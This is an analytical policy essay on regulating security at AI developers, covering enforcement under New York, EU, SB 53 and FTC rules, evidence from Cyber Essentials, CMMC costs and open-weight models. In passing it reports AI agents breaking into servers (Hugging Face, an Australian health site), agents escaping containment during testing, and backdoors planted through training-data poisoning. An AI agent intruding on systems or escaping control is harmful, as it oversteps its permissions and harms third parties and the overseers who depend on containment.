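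New York plans to fund part of its AI oversight with fees from developers, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*. The fees could protect the new oversight office from budget cuts, although the Attorney General must still find the lawyers to bring cases. The law gives private citizens no right to sue, so only the Attorney General can enforce it.

A regulator can also lose its powers when a law expires, as CISA did in 2023 with the law on chemical-plant security. The government had already gone more than a decade without updating its cybersecurity guidance for the plants. An expiry date can force legislators to reconsider a law, which is useful when technology changes quickly. For AI, legislators could instead require a review every few years and keep the existing rules in force until they agree on new ones.

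The EU's AI Act binds developers based abroad if they sell in Europe, according to the European Commission. But the Commission may not be able to collect fines from them. An American company with European offices and customers will probably pay a fine to keep doing business there. A company with no European assets may refuse, and the Commission would then have to rely mainly on keeping its products off the European market.

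Even that may fail if the developer has published its model weights. European companies could no longer lawfully buy the model from the developer, but anyone who had downloaded the weights could keep running them. A developer that never sells in Europe is outside these rules. If one of its agents broke into a European server, prosecutors might be able to use ordinary computer-crime law, but they would need evidence and cooperation from the developer's home country.

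### Enforcement so far

As of late November 2026, no regulator appears to have publicly fined a frontier developer for failing to protect its model weights or contain its agents. Much of the law does not apply yet, including New York's penalties, the EU's high-risk rules and Illinois' audits. Of the fines in the table of current laws, only those under SB 53 and Article 101 could already apply to such a failure. The Commission's first known step was to send information requests in August.

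The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, has also opened an industry-wide investigation covering Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September 2026. Axios reported that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in, so that incident cannot have been the original reason. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, but under this general power it usually cannot fine a company for a first offence. It more often obtains an order requiring the company to change its behaviour, and can seek penalties if the company disobeys.

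Eight states brought consumer-protection cases against OpenAI in October over its claims about ChatGPT, so a victory for the states would not establish how well a developer must guard its model weights.

The Hugging Face break-in shows how hard it may be to punish a security failure under the new laws. SB 53 was in force at the time, but the break-in caused no known deaths or injuries, so it may not count as a critical safety incident. California would then probably have to show that OpenAI had broken its own published framework or made a misleading statement about it. A violation of the framework would be difficult to show if it made only a general promise to monitor agents, because OpenAI's staff did investigate the alert in June.

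## What compliance achieves and what it costs

Penalties can make a company follow a security rule, but the rule is worth having only if companies that follow it suffer fewer or smaller breaches. Mitch and colleagues had too little public data to tell which American regimes give the best security. Britain has better data, but it covers ordinary computer security.

### Insurance claims under Cyber Essentials

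Cyber Essentials is a British government scheme that certifies organisations of any size. An applicant must have five basic protections: firewalls, secure settings, limits on user accounts, defences against malicious software, and up-to-date software. For the basic certificate, the applicant completes an online assessment, which someone at board level signs. For the "Plus" certificate, an independent assessor also tests the applicant's systems. Organisations must renew either certificate every year.

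Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), which the UK government commissioned, cites 2022 insurance data showing that certified organisations made 80% fewer claims than organisations with the same policy but no certificate. NCSC attributes a later figure of 92% to the company that provides free insurance with the certificate. In a speech the government published as *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, the cybersecurity minister said this proved that the scheme improves security.

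It doesn't quite prove that, because careful organisations may be more likely to apply. Suppose careful firms have a 1% chance of making a claim each year, careless firms have a 5% chance, and the certificate has no effect at all:

| Group of 1,000 firms | Careful | Careless | Expected claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 900 | 100 | 14 |
| Not certified | 100 | 900 | 46 |

The certified firms would make about 70% fewer claims even if the certificate did nothing. But if careless firms are five times as likely to claim as careful ones, self-selection can produce a gap of at most 80%. For self-selection alone to produce a gap of 92%, careless firms would have to be at least 12.5 times as likely to claim. That is possible, but it is a large difference between firms with the same policy, so the protections probably account for some of the gap.

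Pye Tait Consulting also surveyed 606 current and former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never held a certificate, mostly about their opinions. Of the holders, 91% said the scheme had made them more confident of their protection against common attacks. But the organisations without certificates were about as confident, and the evaluators suspected that many of these were overconfident. Holders also thought it highly likely that they would have adopted the protections anyway. If they are right, the certificate changed little, although some said in interviews that applying had revealed weaknesses they hadn't known about.

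One case partly avoids the problem of self-selection. NCSC reports that a large wealth management company asked its whole network of more than 2,800 partner businesses to obtain the Plus certificate, and that security incidents then fell by around 80%. However, NCSC's summary gives no comparison group, and the company may have made other improvements at the same time. In the survey, only 8% of certificate holders had noticed fewer incidents since they began using the scheme to manage supplier risks, while 57% said it was too difficult to tell.

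About a third of certificate holders said they first applied mainly because a government contract required it. Researchers could compare these firms with similar firms whose contracts fell just outside the requirement. Firms would be in one group or the other because of their contracts rather than how much they cared about security, so a difference in breaches would be much better evidence that the certificate works.

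Even an effective voluntary scheme achieves little if few organisations join. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reports that just over 31,000 of more than five million eligible British organisations held a Cyber Essentials certificate about ten years after the scheme began. If all organisations faced the same risk and certification prevented 92% of attacks, the scheme would have reduced attacks nationally by less than 0.6%. Uptake has since grown. The UK government counted 38,591 Cyber Essentials certificates and 12,477 Cyber Essentials Plus certificates issued in the year to June 2025.

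### What this means for AI developers

Cyber Essentials protects against common attacks by people with widely available tools. Its designers don't claim that it stops a skilled attacker pursuing a particular target. The insurance data therefore supports requiring basic protections at AI companies, but it can't show whether RAND's SL4 would keep a foreign intelligence service away from model weights.

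Organisations certified for good security management may still lack basic protections. Pye Tait Consulting found 53 organisations certified under ISO 27001, a broad international standard for managing information security, but not under Cyber Essentials. More than four in ten of them said they met only some of the five basic protections that Cyber Essentials requires. The sample is small, but an AI regulator should be cautious about accepting a general security certificate in place of checks on specific controls.

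Nobody appears to have published an outcome study of an AI security regime. Most of the rules are too recent, and there are few frontier developers to study. If ten developers each had a 10% chance of having their model weights stolen in any year, and a law halved that chance, a researcher would expect about ten thefts in the decade before the law and five in the decade after. But if the law had no effect and 15 thefts fell at random across the two decades, at least ten of them would fall in the first decade about 15% of the time. Twenty years of data might therefore not show whether the law worked, and some thefts would probably never become known.

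Regulators can learn more quickly from events that happen often, such as failed break-ins, near-misses and penetration tests. They should start collecting this data before a new law takes effect, or they will have nothing to compare later figures with. Australia still has time to do this, since its protections for frontier AI have no start date.

### The cost of checking defence contractors

The US Department of Defense replaced its reliance on contractors' own assurances with a certification scheme called CMMC. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reports that the department estimates the scheme's cost at about $4.0 billion a year over 20 years, including the government's own costs. With a lower discount rate (the rate used to convert future costs into present ones), the estimate is $4.2 billion a year. There are about 220,000 defence contractors and subcontractors, according to the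 final rule in the Federal Register (2024), so the average is roughly $18,000 a year for each company.

Costs vary widely around this average. Before the rule became final, DefenseScoop reported estimates that the simplest annual self-assessment would cost a small company nearly $6,000 and a larger one about $4,000. The small company may pay more because it has to hire outside help, which the Department included in its estimates after companies complained that earlier figures were too low. At these prices, the assessment would cost 2% of revenue for a workshop with revenue of $300,000 and 0.0004% for a contractor with revenue of $1 billion.

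The estimates for the first two levels of CMMC also leave out the cost of the security measures. The Department reasoned that existing contracts already required these measures, so companies should have paid for them years ago. This makes sense as accounting, but the same rule cites the 2019 audit, which found that contractors had not carried them out consistently. A company that never set up multifactor authentication must now pay for both that and the assessment, so it can't use the official figure as a budget.

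An AI regulator could make the same mistake on a larger scale. For a frontier developer, the audit would probably cost far less than the changes to its work. Suppose a developer rents 50,000 chips at $2 an hour each, or about $876 million a year. If new security rules made its researchers 5% less productive, about $44 million of that computing time would be wasted each year. An audit fee of $500,000 would be about 1% of that loss. When regulators assess the impact of AI rules, they should therefore ask engineers how each control would change their working day, as well as asking auditors what they charge.

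Legislators can weigh such costs without knowing exactly how well a rule works. If ten developers each spent $50 million a year on compliance, they would spend $500 million a year in total. If the theft of a frontier model would cause $10 billion of harm, the rule would break even by preventing one theft every 20 years. If the harm were only $1 billion, it would have to prevent one every two years. Much of the disagreement about regulation is about the size of this harm, which nobody can yet measure.

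### Box-ticking and outdated rules

A common objection to detailed rules is that they encourage a "checklist mentality". One security expert told Mitch and colleagues that organisations may assume they are secure once they reach the end of the list. Detailed rules can also fit some sites badly. A requirement to fence off dangerous chemicals suits an isolated factory, but a university with one chemistry building would do better to control who can enter that building.

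Other companies like detailed rules because they make clear what to do. A security manager who worked with the American rules for classified information said they were easier to follow because they were unambiguous. There is also some evidence that companies go beyond the minimum. In the British survey, 76% of certificate holders said they had taken steps beyond the five protections. The answers were self-reported, and some holders would have taken those steps without the scheme, but the figure doesn't suggest that a short list of basic controls usually replaces judgement. The risk of that is greater with a list of several hundred controls, which can occupy a security team all year.

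Rules also become outdated. Some American chemical plants found that their old cybersecurity guidance no longer applied to them. This is a reason to schedule revisions rather than do without rules. The British government reviews the Cyber Essentials controls every 12 months. An AI law could state the lasting goals, such as keeping the weights away from unauthorised people, and leave the list of measures to a body that revises it every year. Companies would need some notice of each change, especially if it affects buildings or chips. Comiter cited the pace of change as a reason to rely mainly on education for users outside the most dangerous fields.

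### Small firms and competition

Large companies can bear fixed costs more easily, so security rules can protect them from new competitors. Mitch and colleagues found that many businesses, particularly start-ups with fewer than 50 employees, see the American security requirements for defence work as a serious barrier to entry. Some give up such work altogether. The Department of Defense offers free advice and training, but companies still need staff time to use them. According to Faegre Drinker's *Department of Defense Publishes Final Rule to Implement and Enforce Cybersecurity Standards*, the Department expects the contract rule that puts CMMC into effect to affect more than 337,000 companies, nearly 230,000 of them small.

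A certificate can also help a small company compete, because a large customer may trust a well-known supplier but have no idea whether a new one is secure. In the British survey, 61% of certificate holders said they were more likely to choose a certified supplier, and 76% said their certificate made it easier to satisfy their own customers' security checks. For a small company that would otherwise answer 30 different questionnaires, the time saved may be worth more than the certificate costs. But only companies that can afford to qualify benefit, and they may take business from those that can't.

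Security rules are unlikely to be the main barrier to entry in frontier AI, because a start-up that can pay hundreds of millions of dollars for computing power can also pay for a security team. They are much more likely to be a barrier for a company with 12 employees that adapts an existing model for dentists. Regulators can spare such a company most of the burden by basing requirements on the harm a breach could cause, and by letting it rely on the original developer's evidence for the parts of the system it did not change. This relief should not extend to a small company that holds the weights of a dangerous model.

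### Rivals in other countries

American developers may object that strict rules would slow them down while competitors in China work under looser ones. Mitch and colleagues take this risk seriously. If security measures made a developer 5% slower, a year's work would take about 19 days longer, which could matter in a close race.

Unlike many other regulations, security rules also protect the lead the developer worries about losing. A rival that steals the finished weights gains the whole year's work at once. The developer should accept a 19-day delay if it believes the measures will prevent such a theft.

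This reply works only for rules that prevent theft. Writing a public framework or filing quarterly reports takes time without directly protecting the weights. A government worried about foreign competition should therefore cut paperwork before it loosens controls on copying the weights. Applying the rules to foreign companies that sell in its market would narrow the gap but not close it.

### Models that anyone can download

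Some developers publish their weights so that other people can run and adapt the model. Once the weights are public, a rule against stealing them has no purpose. A law requiring developers to keep the weights of every powerful model secret would ban publication, perhaps without legislators having debated whether they wanted that.

Other security duties still make sense for such models:

- Before publication, the developer can test what the model can do and decide whether to release it. This is the last point at which it can change its mind.
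- It can protect the training data against poisoning. A backdoor in a popular free model could end up in thousands of products.
- It can publish a signed hash of the file, so that users can check that nobody has replaced it with an altered version.
- It can contain its agents during training and testing, since an agent that escapes can do the same damage whether or not the developer later publishes the weights.

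Theft before a planned release also matters less than theft of a model the developer plans to keep private. If a developer will publish its weights in six weeks, a thief gains only six weeks of early access. But the developer might discover a dangerous ability during that time and cancel the release, so it should protect the weights until it has made a final decision.

Publishing a model has benefits that a security rule could eliminate. Researchers can examine the model without asking permission, and companies can run it without sending confidential data to the developer. Hugging Face relied on such a model to investigate the July attack. The objection holds for theft after release, but it does not justify exempting developers of open models from all security rules. If a model could help people cause very serious harm, the important decision is whether to publish it, and laws on data protection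 and server security are a poor way to make that decision.

### Secrecy and outside checks

Security also conflicts with openness in systems that make decisions about people. Comiter gives the example of software that helps courts decide on bail. Outsiders checking whether it treats people fairly may want to see its training data, methods and model, and to test it freely. Comiter points out that publishing these is also one of the worst things an operator can do for security. He suggests that a trusted third party carry out the audit instead.

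Suppose an auditor gives the software 10,000 pairs of invented cases, with the two cases in each pair identical except for the defendant's race. The auditor can publish how often the recommendation changes without publishing the model or anyone's criminal record. This would give readers important evidence about the software's fairness while revealing very little to an attacker.

The weakness of this solution is that the public has to trust the auditor. A defendant's lawyer might want to test a case the auditor never considered, and journalists and academics often find problems that an official examiner has missed. The operator could let approved outsiders run their own tests on a protected machine, with a limit on the number of questions. It should also have to explain what an attacker could do with each item it keeps secret, because a company could use "security" as an excuse to hide a biased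 model. If the operator can't allow enough checking without making the system easy to attack, that is a good reason not to use AI for bail decisions.

### Positions in 2026

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) wants lawmakers to build on established security practice. In September, Hoffman-Andrews and colleagues asked them to focus on risks shown by recent incidents and to close gaps in the law that let AI companies take unreasonable risks with the public's security. In November, McKinney and Python (2026) repeated in *EFF’s AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework* that basic precautions would probably have prevented the break-ins at Hugging Face and the Australian health website. They added that developers had monitored their tests badly and so found most of the incidents long afterwards.

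This approach is practical because regulators and auditors already understand isolation, access control and monitoring, so they would not have to wait for a new science of AI security. It also avoids expensive rules against dangers that may never appear. But focusing on demonstrated risks works badly for the theft of weights by a foreign state. The first proven case might be the one that does the most damage, and no later law could recover the stolen file. Legislators therefore have less reason to wait for evidence of this risk than they do for harms they can reverse.

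Some developers also want mandatory national safety rules, and Reuters reported in September that OpenAI was pushing for them. A developer may have commercial as well as public-spirited reasons. A common standard would stop competitors from saving money by neglecting security, and a single national law could be simpler to follow than different laws in California, New York and Illinois. Whether a national law improved security would depend on its details, since a weak one that replaced stronger state laws could leave the public worse off.

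The Trump administration has preferred voluntary measures for industry, such as the White House accord and the October incident practices, but it is firmer about the systems the government itself uses. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025, quoted by Mitch and colleagues, calls the promotion of secure AI "a core activity of the U.S. government" and emphasises systems for national security. Two months later, the Department of Defense issued the contract rule for CMMC, which requires suppliers to show that they meet the department's security requirements before they can win the relevant contracts.

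As a result, a small workshop that receives sensitive drawings of an aircraft part from the Pentagon must prove its computers are secure, while a frontier developer that does no defence work has no comparable federal duty to protect its model weights, even if their theft would do far more harm.
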